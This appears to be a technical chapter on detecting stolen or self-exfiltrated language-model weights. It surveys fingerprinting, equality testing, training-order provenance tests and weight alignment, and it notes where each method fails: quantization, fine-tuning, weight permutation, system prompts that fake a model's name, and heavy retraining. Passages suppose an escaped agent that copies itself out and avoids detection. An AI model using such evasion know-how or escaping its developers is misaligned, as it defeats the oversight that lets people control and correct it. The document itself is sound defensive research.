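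### What a public search misses

The largest gap in detection is a copy used privately, by an intelligence agency or inside a company's own network. Decoys help only if the copy attacks them, and an agency that chooses its targets carefully may never use its copy to attack one.

Public searches also miss copies behind passwords, in private hub repositories, or sold only to invited customers. A self-contained escaped agent would be just as hard to find, unless it began selling access or attacking other systems.

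An empty search is much better evidence against a public leak than against theft by a state. After a leak like miqu, the files tend to spread, and many people have reason to publicize them. If a state steals the weights, the developer may never have anything to test except text it suspects came from its model.

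## Testing a suspect by its answers

A search of this kind gives the developer a list of endpoints, most of which return only text. A developer that planted nothing in the model before losing it has to rely on natural fingerprints.

Natural fingerprints are common in models' text, though some are faint. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had six open-weight models continue the opening words of web pages, and trained a classifier to name the model behind each text. After training on a million texts per model, the classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They then trained three small models of their own on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The classifier still named the right model for 46% of texts, compared with 33% for guessing. A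 different seed alone can therefore leave a trace, but the developer may need many answers to detect it.

### Why a model's own name proves little

The easiest test is to ask the suspect what model it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong answer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. A model can learn another model's name from its training data, so an endpoint that identifies itself as Claude may be running weights unrelated to Anthropic's.

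The operator can also tell the model what name to give. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a system prompt to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's Llama, and identification by name became much less accurate. Some models occasionally contradicted the prompt and named their real developer. Such an answer is better evidence than an ordinary one because the operator didn't ask for it, but the name could still come from the model's training data.

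Even a truthful answer is too vague to show which of a developer's models is running. The models gave their family and developer, but questions about their size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A developer looking for a stolen internal model has to distinguish it from the models it has released, and an endpoint that relays queries to a released model would give the same name. Investigators can treat a claimed name as a reason to test an endpoint further, but they can't rule out an endpoint because its model denies the name.

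### Choosing from a list of known models

LLMmap, the program that Zhang and colleagues used to audit resellers, uses better questions. Pasquini and colleagues looked for prompts that different models answer differently, but that one model answers similarly under any system prompt or sampling temperature. "What's your data cutoff date?" is useful even if the model gives a false date, as long as it gives the same one each time. The program sends eight prompts, and a neural network trained on earlier answers picks the most likely of 42 model versions. It was right more than 95% of the time, including when the model ran inside an application that added documents to its prompts.

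That accuracy applies only to models on the list. Like the traffic classifiers, the network has no "none of these" output, so if an endpoint runs a 43rd model, the network may identify it as the developer's because the other listed models fit even less well. The network's confidence score doesn't help much in catching this error, since it only reflects how the listed models compare with one another.

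A second version of LLMmap avoids the forced choice. It turns the eight answers into a signature, a list of 384 numbers, and measures the distance from that signature to each stored one. The developer can then reject any match beyond a certain distance. But a modified copy will also be some distance from the original, so the method works only if unrelated models are usually further away than modified copies.

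Later tests suggest that the signatures often fail to identify a model's parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used them to look for the parents of 22 suspect models. The true parent ranked first for only five of them and in the top three for 11. The AUC was about 0.70, meaning that a true parent and descendant looked more alike than an unrelated pair about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

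*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMmap identifies descendants of Llama-3-8B. Among models that had been trained further, LLMmap flagged 79% of the descendants and 8% of the unrelated models. Among quantized models, it did worse than guessing, flagging 33% of the descendants and 56% of the unrelated models. LLMmap is a reasonable way to shorten a list of suspects, but a match is weak evidence of descent.

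### Comparing answers with the developer's own model

In an equality test, the developer sends the same prompts to its own model and the suspect, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from one model with the same settings.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, so about 250 from the suspect and 250 from the reference. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the test statistic is:

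D = S(reference, reference) + S(suspect, suspect) − 2 × S(reference, suspect)

S is the average number of matching positions. Suppose two reference answers match in 10 positions on average, and so do two suspect answers. If a reference answer and a suspect answer also match in 10, D is 10 + 10 − 20, or zero. If they match in only 8, D is 10 + 10 − 16, or 4. To test whether a D of 4 could be due to chance, the developer shuffles the answers between the two sides and recomputes D, perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffles give a D of 4 or more, the p-value is about 0.012.

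With a false-positive rate of 5%, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the share of real differences it detects) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

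The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect, so an investigator can ask ordinary questions without conspicuously repeating them. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) generate many answers to each prompt with the reference model, and score every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its own tokens rank. They find where the suspect's score falls among the reference model's scores, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Every position is equally likely if the suspect is the same model, whereas a different model's positions tend to bunch together.

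The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. The formula compares the positions with evenly spaced ones. For four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the formula gives 0.02 for them. It gives 0.61 for positions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this method detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 more reliably than Model Equality Testing did with the same number of queries.

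### Why a good audit makes a poor search

Sensitivity to quantization is useful to a customer who pays for the full model and wants to know if the provider is quietly running a 4-bit version. A developer looking for stolen weights expects to find a 4-bit copy, as with miqu-1-70b, and needs a test that connects it with the original. An equality test reports the 4-bit copy as different, just as it would an unrelated model. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that fingerprints should stay stable when someone fine-tunes or redeploys a model, whereas their audit needs to detect such changes.

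Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They are therefore useless for an audit that needs to tell the two versions apart. The result is still encouraging for a search for stolen weights, because a classifier that recognises the original should also recognise an 8-bit copy.

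Equality tests can also miss a copy with unchanged weights, because the operator's settings affect the answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models against themselves under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a difference in 29 of 30 trials, and LLMmap did so in 19. These errors are false accusations in an audit, but they would be missed copies in a search for stolen weights.

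Gao and colleagues used an equality test to compare 13 models with one another. The test always detected the difference between models from separate families, and only pairs within the Llama family sometimes passed. An unrelated model should therefore rarely pass, so a suspect that passes is most likely a relay or a nearly unchanged copy with similar settings.

This reasoning depends on the test having enough power. Cai and colleagues found that its power against 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20%, far less than Gao and colleagues' overall figure. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the test alongside LLMmap in their reseller audit, caution that a pass covers only the answers sampled. Before drawing any conclusion from a pass, the developer should check that known unrelated models fail the test with the same prompts and number of answers.

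D is also an unreliable measure of how closely two models are related. It tends to be smaller within a model family, but some of the commercial Llama endpoints were further from Meta's reference than an entirely different model would have been.

### A test that tolerates ordinary settings

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit that ignores honest differences in how providers run a model. It takes 200 answers, one per prompt, and works in three steps:

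1. The auditor runs each answer through the reference model and adds up how improbable its tokens are. The score z is the excess over what the reference would produce on average, divided by the standard deviation.
2. The auditor picks the single temperature at which the 200 scores add up as nearly as possible to zero. This absorbs settings that make all the answers a little more or less predictable.
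3. It counts the answers that still have z above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations normally produce.

Suppose the reference would average 30 units of improbability on an answer, with a standard deviation of 6. An answer with 52 units has a z of 3.7 and counts as atypical. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the reference under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, including several temperatures, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights. This gave thresholds of five to eight atypical answers in 200.

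The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. When providers secretly answered only 10% of requests with another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When Mei and colleagues required Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest configurations, neither detected any of this partial substitution.

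This tolerance is closer to what a search for stolen weights needs. On answers of up to 30 tokens, services using 4-bit weights almost always passed. On longer answers, the 4-bit Qwen services still passed, but the 4-bit Gemma services failed 2% to 53% of audits. Some of those Gemma services also ignored the requested temperature or added their own system prompt. A developer could treat a pass as a sign that the suspect may be running the developer's model, because an unrelated model answering every request should fail easily.

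However, this would be a new use for the test, which Mei and colleagues did not try on fine-tuned copies. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. The developer may therefore be unable to tell from a pass which version of its model it has found, or whether the model is a stolen internal one or a similar one already on sale.

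### Prompts made to pick out descendants

The most direct approach is to look for prompts on which a model's descendants agree with it and other models don't. Hu and colleagues' method, LLMPrint, uses the developer's access to its own weights to construct them:

1. The developer chooses two words, such as "copper" and "lantern".
2. It writes the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adds a string of tokens after it.
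3. A program repeatedly swaps tokens in the string, keeping the swaps that make the model slightly more likely to answer "copper" than "lantern", and unlikely to answer anything else.
4. The developer does the same for about 300 pairs of words.

The model's preference between two answers has to be slight. Every competent model prefers "Canberra" to "banana" as the capital of Australia, so that preference can't distinguish one model from another. A near tie depends on small details of the weights, and an unrelated model could easily prefer the other answer. Suppressing all other answers helps the comparison keep working after the model is modified. Some near ties will still flip in a modified copy, so the developer counts how many of the 300 preferences remain.

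If the developer has probability access, it sends each prompt once and checks which word is more likely. With text access, it sends each prompt 100 times and counts which word comes up more often, for a total of 30,000 very short queries. In both cases, it then calculates the share of preferences that match the original model's.

The developer sets the threshold using models known to be unrelated to its own. If μ is their average share of matches and σ is the standard deviation, the developer declares the suspect a descendant when its share reaches μ + zσ, with z chosen in advance. Suppose unrelated models match 52% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. At z = 3, the threshold is 64%, or 192 matches out of 300.

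Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five original models and 693 of their descendants from Hugging Face. With text access, it found 87% to 96% of the descendants that had been trained further and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the original. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. LLMPrint found 83% of the quantized descendants of Llama-3-8B, on which LLMmap had done so badly, with no false positives. Most of the descendants it missed had lost much of their general ability.

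The false-positive rates are less certain than they would be from hundreds of independent tests. The unrelated models for each original all descended from the other four originals, so the tests covered only four independent starting points. Further tests on originals with 14 and 20 billion weights gave similar results, but frontier models are far larger.

The developer can prepare the prompts after the weights have been stolen or have escaped. Preparing 300 prompts for Llama-3-8B took about 60 hours on one GPU. The prompts end in strange-looking token strings, so an operator might filter them out, but two filters built to catch such prompts let through 81% and 95% of them. As with planted pairs, the developer should keep the prompts secret.

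Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use ordinary prompts and measure how a model's answers change when the prompts are reworded. Their method, ZeroPrint, starts with two programming tasks and makes four variants of each by replacing words with close substitutes. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for a total of 200 queries.

A separate program turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every variant, ZeroPrint calculates how far the prompt and the average answer each moved from the original. A regression then estimates the Jacobian, a matrix that links the two movements. If the suspect's matrix correlates strongly enough with the developer's, ZeroPrint counts the suspect as a descendant. The idea is that two unrelated models may give similar answers, but those answers may change differently when the question changes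 slightly.

Shao and colleagues tested this on LeafBench, a collection of 149 variants of seven original models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones. The table shows how many descendants each method found with its threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Descendants found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Text | 25% | 0.63 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 33% | 0.66 |
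| ZeroPrint | Text | 37% | 0.72 |
| REEF, which compares internal states | Weights | 63% | 0.90 |

ZeroPrint did best of the text-only methods here, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the descendants. Using 14 variants of each task instead of four raised its AUC to 0.78. Its results also depend on the operator's settings. When Fang and colleagues tested five models against themselves, ZeroPrint reported a difference in 23 of 30 trials.

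LLMPrint's results look far better, but Hu and colleagues used 150 times as many queries and tested easier suspects, with no distilled models or altered system prompts in the main tests. Until someone tests both methods on the same models, no one can say how much of the gap comes from the methods themselves.

### Shared mistakes, and the Llama3-V case

Right answers are poor evidence that two models are related, because good models tend to give the same ones. Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, looks for obscure questions that a model answers consistently, whether correctly or not. For example, a model might always give the height of a little-known hill as 1,412 metres when it is 1,386. An unrelated model is unlikely to make the same mistake.

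The auditor finds such questions by having the reference model propose obscure numerical facts, asking it about each one several times under different settings, and keeping those that always get the same answer. In a test with four models, each model repeated its recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the others gave matching answers 44% to 79% of the time. Questions about common facts separated the models much less, and on the most obscure facts the models rarely repeated their own answers.

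In an audit of 16 commercial endpoints, KBF caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a provider money or trouble, with no false alarms. It also raised no false alarms in the 30 trials with changed settings on which Model Equality Testing failed. The audits used 105 to 681 questions, depending on the model, and a later audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. A developer searching for stolen weights would have to reverse the test by measuring how often unrelated models agree with its own model's answers and looking for a suspect that agrees much more often. The substitution audit didn't measure how much fine-tuning would reduce a real copy's score.

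In the best-known public case of copying exposed by a model's answers, the evidence was similar. In May 2024, a team of three, including two Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that could read images, and presented it as their own work built on Meta's Llama 3. Users noticed that its code and configuration closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model developed by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

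The MiniCPM developers then tested whether Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips. They had trained their own model to do this, using images that they had scanned and labelled themselves and had not published. Llama3-V could read the characters, and it made many of the same mistakes as their model. Two members of the Llama3-V team apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

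The skill was persuasive because it had no obvious innocent explanation. Both models were built on Llama 3, which could account for similar writing or general knowledge, but not for reading characters from a private collection of images. The shared mistakes made coincidence even less likely. A character has one correct reading and many wrong ones, so two models that learned separately should often make different mistakes. If both misread the same 100 characters, and each character had ten equally plausible wrong readings, they would agree on about ten by chance.

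Llama3-V's answers alone could not rule out that someone had trained it on MiniCPM's readings of the slips. But that would have required suitable images of the slips, and the matching code pointed to direct copying. MiniCPM's weights were public, so the dispute was about credit rather than theft. A developer whose closed model goes missing can look for a comparable skill that the model learned from unpublished training data, even if the developer didn't plant one deliberately. If a suspect has the skill and repeats the model's characteristic errors, the developer still has to check its own logs to see whether the suspect is relaying questions to the developer's model.

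## Testing a suspect against the developer's training record

Few cases are as clear as Llama3-V's, because unrelated models can look related if they learned from much of the same text. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for descent by counting how often two models produce the same tokens and comparing the result with the scores of models known to be unrelated. The researchers report that, on two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were real descendants, and the test found 80% to 90% of the descendants.

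Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a case where this test wrongly identifies a separately trained model as a copy. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Its developers trained most sizes twice, once on the full data and once with duplicate documents removed. The two versions with 1.4 billion weights were trained separately, yet their similarity score was 0.798. A real descendant of the first version scored only 0.771, and models from other families scored between 0.49 and 0.65. The test gave the separately trained pair a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, which would look like almost certain proof of copying. The unrelated models used as the baseline had learned from other data, so the baseline didn't measure how similar two separately trained models can become when they learn from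 the same text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test checks a suspect model for signs of the order of the developer's training examples. Shared data can't explain these signs, because two companies that train on the same web pages each shuffle them separately. To run the test, the developer needs its training record, which logs the examples used and their order.

### The trace that training order leaves

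A model that trains on a passage gets better at predicting it, then partly forgets it while training on other text. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), by a co-author of the test, shows this for one passage inserted into the training of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The loss on the passage, which is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability, fell from 2.74 to about 2.48 within about 25 training steps. By step 200 it had risen to between 2.50 and 2.55.

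Models forget gradually, so they predict recently seen examples slightly better than earlier ones. After 80,000 steps of one training run, the model predicted examples from step 75,000 best, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It did worst on examples it would not see until step 100,000. A model trained on a different sequence did not show this pattern.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount that early experiments on Pythia suggested that training order made no difference, but later work with better methods found that it did. Potts thinks the early experiments missed the effect because they counted only passages that the model could reproduce word for word. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, also found evidence of the effect inside a model. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, and could tell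 from its internal activity, with about 90% accuracy, whether a fact came from the first set or the last.

### Why shuffling makes the p-value exact

The basic test has three steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of examples from its training record and notes when the model saw each one.
2. It obtains the suspect's log-likelihood for each example, a measure of how probable the suspect finds the text.
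3. It ranks the examples by training order and by likelihood, and calculates the Spearman correlation, ρ, between the two rankings. This runs from −1 to 1, and is close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

A copy should have a slightly positive ρ, because it assigns slightly higher probability to examples from later in training. To check whether a result could be luck, the developer can shuffle the training order 999 times, recalculate ρ each time, and compare these values with the ρ from the real order. If the suspect is unrelated, the real order is equivalent to one more random shuffle, because the developer produced it by shuffling. It therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest ρ.

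This reasoning holds for any examples, however closely the suspect's training data resembles them. The thresholds in LLMPrint and similar tests are less reliable because they depend on the developer having a representative sample of unrelated models.

The developer doesn't have to carry out the shuffles, because statisticians know how ρ varies across random orders. For n examples, it calculates

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

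and looks up how often chance alone would produce a t that large. Suppose ρ is 0.01, a correlation far too weak to see on a graph. With 100,000 examples, t is about 3.2, and an unrelated model would score that high about 8 times in 10,000. With one million examples, t is about 10 and the p-value is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. (Both p-values count only positive correlations, since those are what a copy should produce.) The trace is no stronger in the second case, but t, like a watermark's z-score, grows with the square root of the sample.

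Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, a million examples would give a t-statistic of only 1, which is too low to count as evidence. The developer would need ten million examples to reach 3.2.

The p-value is exact only if the developer actually shuffled its data. Other exact tests of what a model trained on also rely on randomness introduced before training, according to *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026). Developers commonly shuffle their data anyway, so the method requires no change to the model, unlike a planted fingerprint or a watermark. As with planted pairs, the developer should deposit a dated hash of the record beforehand. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could sort documents by how well a rival's model predicts them and present the result as its own training order.

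### What a comparison model adds

Likelihood varies mostly because some texts are easier to predict than others, not because of memorization. Any competent model predicts a recipe better than a list of part numbers, no matter when each appeared in its training. The developer can remove much of this variation by subtracting the log-likelihood that a second, unrelated model gives to the same text. The result more clearly reflects what the suspect memorized. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that this cut the number of queries needed to about a tenth, which is equivalent to making the correlation about three times as strong.

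The test works best when the comparison model closely matches the suspect. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model trained on deduplicated data, using 20 million tokens of that data. Without a comparison model, the p-value was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, 10⁻¹⁵ with a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the other 6.9-billion-weight Pythia. The comparison model must not have been trained on the examples in the same order, because its own memorization would distort the result.

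Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much a good comparison model helps in a related task, detecting whether a model was trained on particular documents. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, its long first stage of training on general text, and inserted 7,814 documents, each with a similar partner that they left out. For an 80% chance of detecting the training on the inserted documents at a p-value of 0.05, a tester would need 13 pairs with an otherwise identical model for comparison, 14 with a model that had seen the data in a different order, and 87 with a version saved before this repeated training began.

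A developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model just for comparison. It may already have smaller models from planning the main run, and it could use those instead if they were trained on similar data in a different order.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models derived from Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights. Their makers had fine-tuned them on instructions or human preferences, or averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 34 of them. (The paper's abstract counts six exceptions, but its full results list seven.)

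Four of the seven exceptions still had p-values below 2 in 100,000. The test effectively missed the other three, with p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. All three came from Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights. Their loss on pretraining text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so they gave a typical token of that text a probability roughly 4 to 13 times lower than before. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection only with a large drop in quality. That may be too reassuring, since a model fine-tuned for a narrow job could become bad at predicting general text and still do the job well.

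As expected, six control models that had not trained in either Pythia order, including Llama 3 8B, had p-values above 0.1 in every test. The test also exposed a labelling mistake. The 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model described as deduplicated had a p-value of 0.91 against the order in its documentation, and about 10⁻⁶⁰ against the order of the data with duplicates. It had almost certainly trained on the data with duplicates, and researchers had been using it under the wrong description.

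The trace also remained detectable after more training than most thieves would pay for. A Pythia model trained for 140,000 steps still matched the order of the training data from its first 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. An OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after 544 billion further tokens of pretraining. A later OLMo version gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ after 2.3 trillion further tokens, but the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

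The trace also seems to survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through OLMo's official post-training, including reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect of having seen a document remained. The effect on individual documents changed much more, but an order test relies on the average over many thousands of examples.

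### Endpoints that give less than full probabilities

The test is easiest when the developer has access to the suspect's weights. Scoring a million 64-token examples took about 75 minutes on one GPU for a model with 6.9 billion weights. The developer could also compare the suspect's weights directly with its own.

Many endpoints give probabilities only for the tokens they generate, so the developer has to send each example in growing pieces, with one request for each token after the first. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. Sending these as eight million examples of eight tokens would cost about $179 at the May 2025 price of GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model. The traffic is a bigger problem than the cost, because the 56 million requests would take six and a half days at 100 a second, and an operator would probably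 notice.

With only text access, the developer can send the first 16 tokens of a training example and check whether the suspect's next token matches the training record. Each answer shows only a match or a mismatch, but many answers together approximate the token probabilities that the developer can't see. Using three million examples from OLMo 7B's training data, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ with one attempt per example and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ with four. Sixteen attempts gave 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, no improvement over four.

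This trial used an unmodified base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A chat service might instead comment on the fragment or ask what the user wants, and we don't know how well the method would work there. A relay would also pass the test, so the developer should search its official logs for the fragments it sent.

### Text from a suspect that nobody can query

An escaped agent may never answer the developer's prompts, so the developer might have only its emails, forum posts or code. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for such cases.

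The first test relies on models' tendency to reuse phrases from their training data, especially data used late in training. The developer splits its training record into batches, counts how many phrases of up to eight tokens the suspect's text shares with each batch, and checks whether later batches have more matches. The test requires a searchable index of the training data but no new training.

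The table gives the median p-values for text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. The columns on the right give the values after the model continued training beyond the part of the record used in the test.

| Tokens of text | No further training | 10% more training | 30% more | 43% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.093 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
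| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

With 640,000 tokens, the median p-value was 0.30 even when the model had not been trained further. Kuditipudi and colleagues say the test needs several hundred thousand tokens, but by these results it needs more than a million, or about ten novels' worth. They accept that this rules out short pieces such as social media posts, and suggest using the test to estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from a model. The test also worked less well on text generated at low temperature, probably because such text is less varied.

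The second test needs far less text but much more computing. The developer goes back to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved shortly before the end of training, and repeats the last part of training several times with the same data in new random orders. It then measures how probable the suspect's text is under the original model and under each retrained copy. All of them have learned from the same examples, so if the original finds the text unusually probable, the likely reason is that the text came from a model with the original's exact history. The result is a z-score:

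z = (original's score − average score of the retrained copies) / standard deviation of the retrained copies' scores

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this mainly on a tiny model with three million weights, trained on simple children's stories. After repeating the last 2% of training, they obtained p-values below 0.001 from as few as 320 tokens, about the length of a long email. The test failed, even with 32,000 tokens, once the suspect had been fine-tuned on more stories amounting to 1% of the original training data. Fine-tuning the developer's models on the suspect's text before scoring it helped when the suspect had been fine-tuned less, but required more text.

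They also tested it on OLMo 2, using three published versions that had finished training on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. They generated text from one version and treated the other two as the retrained copies. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the model with one billion weights and 0.001 for the one with seven billion.

These p-values are much too small. Kuditipudi and colleagues converted the z-scores as if they knew the standard deviation exactly, but two copies give only a very rough estimate of it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a z-score of at least 3 against two copies will arise by luck about one time in eight, not one time in 740 as the conversion implies. In a check on the tiny models, the same conversion gave p-values that were slightly too large. The developer could get an exact p-value by ranking the original among the retrained copies,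 but it would need 999 copies to reach 0.001. Even 20 copies that each repeat the last 1% of training would take a fifth as much compute as the original run.

The second test would be better suited to an agent that copied itself out without modification than to a version that a thief had fine-tuned. Even then, the developer would have to account for its own post-training, which came after the pretraining data that these experiments reshuffled. It could try repeating the last stage of post-training instead. But if that stage was reinforcement learning, the model generated much of its own training material during training, so there may be no fixed set of examples to reorder.

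### Obstacles with a frontier model

Frontier developers train their models in stages and often save their best data for the end. An unrelated model might also predict that cleaner text better, so a correlation across all the stages could make it look like a copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by testing within a single stage in which the developer shuffled the data. This also helps a company that built its product on someone else's open-weight model, because it can use the data order from its own training.

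Even within a stage, later examples don't always leave a much stronger trace. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights, as training goes on. In Banaei and colleagues' run, early documents at first had almost four times as much effect as late ones, but the model had longer to forget them. By the end, these effects nearly cancelled out. The latest documents kept an advantage of about 0.008 in log-likelihood per token over the earliest, about a third of the average effect of seeing a document at all. With more than 4,000 documents, this advantage was still clearly above zero, but another learning-rate schedule could erase or reverse it.

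A developer could deal with this by measuring the pattern in its own model in advance and then testing suspects for it. The shuffling argument gives an exact p-value for any measure of fit, as long as the developer chooses the measure before looking at the suspect.

Keeping the training record secret is a problem if the developer has to convince anyone else. Training data is commercially sensitive and may expose the company to copyright claims, and every query shows a piece of it to whoever runs the suspect model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the record, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The developer must also have kept the record. Even for OLMo, an unusually open project, the order of one version's second pass through the data was unavailable, so the researchers had to use the first pass, which had left a fainter trace, and test five times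 as many examples.

The largest model in these tests had 12 billion weights, so nobody knows how many examples a frontier model would require. Larger models remember more of their training data, which should reduce the number, but the OLMo models, which trained on far more data than Pythia, needed at least ten times as many examples. No group outside the original team appears to have replicated the test of descent, and Banaei and colleagues' supporting evidence comes from a single model with one billion weights. A developer could find out how many examples its own models require by running the test on them now, while it still has the complete record and knows the right answer.

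## Comparing weights once a copy is in hand

If the developer obtains the suspect's weight file, it can compare those weights directly with its own, in some cases in less than a minute. The file is easiest to get when someone uploads it to a public site, as happened with miqu-1-70b. The police may also seize a server, or a cloud host may agree to preserve a customer's disk. The files on these machines are often encrypted, so investigators may have to read the weights from memory before anyone switches the machine off.

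The developer won't want to send its own weights to the police or a hosting company, so it is usually easier to bring the suspect file to the developer, or to a laboratory that everyone trusts. Whoever collects the file should record its hash before handing it over, so that nobody can later say the developer altered it.

### Why comparing weights by position can fail

The simplest method puts all the weights of each model in one long list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities of 0.93 to 0.99 between Llama 2 7B and six fine-tuned versions of it. The original Llama 7B, which Meta trained separately with the same design, scored 0.01.

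This comparison works only while the weights keep their positions. Much of a language model consists of hidden units. Each unit computes a value, multiplies it by an outgoing weight and adds the result to the layer's output. Suppose two units compute 3 and 5 and have outgoing weights of 2 and 1, so they add 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. If the units trade places along with their weights, the total is still 11. It is also 11 if the first unit computes 6 and has an outgoing weight of 1. Changes like these move or alter the numbers in the model's file without changing its answers.

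Such changes can happen without any intent to disguise a copy. Converting a Llama model between two common file formats, for example, reorders some rows of its attention matrices. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the hidden units of Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between the affected matrices and the originals fell to about zero.

Heavy retraining and pruning also weaken the comparison. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 0.51 for Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 but trained on hundreds of billions more tokens. Pruned versions of Llama 2 with smaller matrices scored zero.

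HuRef, a 2024 method, handles reordering by comparing products of weight matrices in which such changes cancel out. It works well on fine-tuned models, but in later tests a long period of further training could erase the match.

### AWM: align first, then compare

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, work out how the dimensions of the two models correspond before comparing them. They use the word embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token, and the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token. The method has five steps:

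1. Keep only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Each column of the embedding table now shows how one dimension varies across the same tokens.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other, ignoring the sign.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of columns with the highest total similarity, and note which pairs have opposite signs.
4. Reorder the dimensions of the original model's query and key matrices to match, and flip signs where necessary.
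5. Score the similarity of each pair of matrices, and average the scores over all layers.

Step 3 is an assignment problem, like giving each of several workers a different job. Suppose column A1 has similarities of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, and A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Taking the best single match first would pair A1 with B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. The other pairing totals 1.65, and a standard algorithm finds it without trying every possibility.

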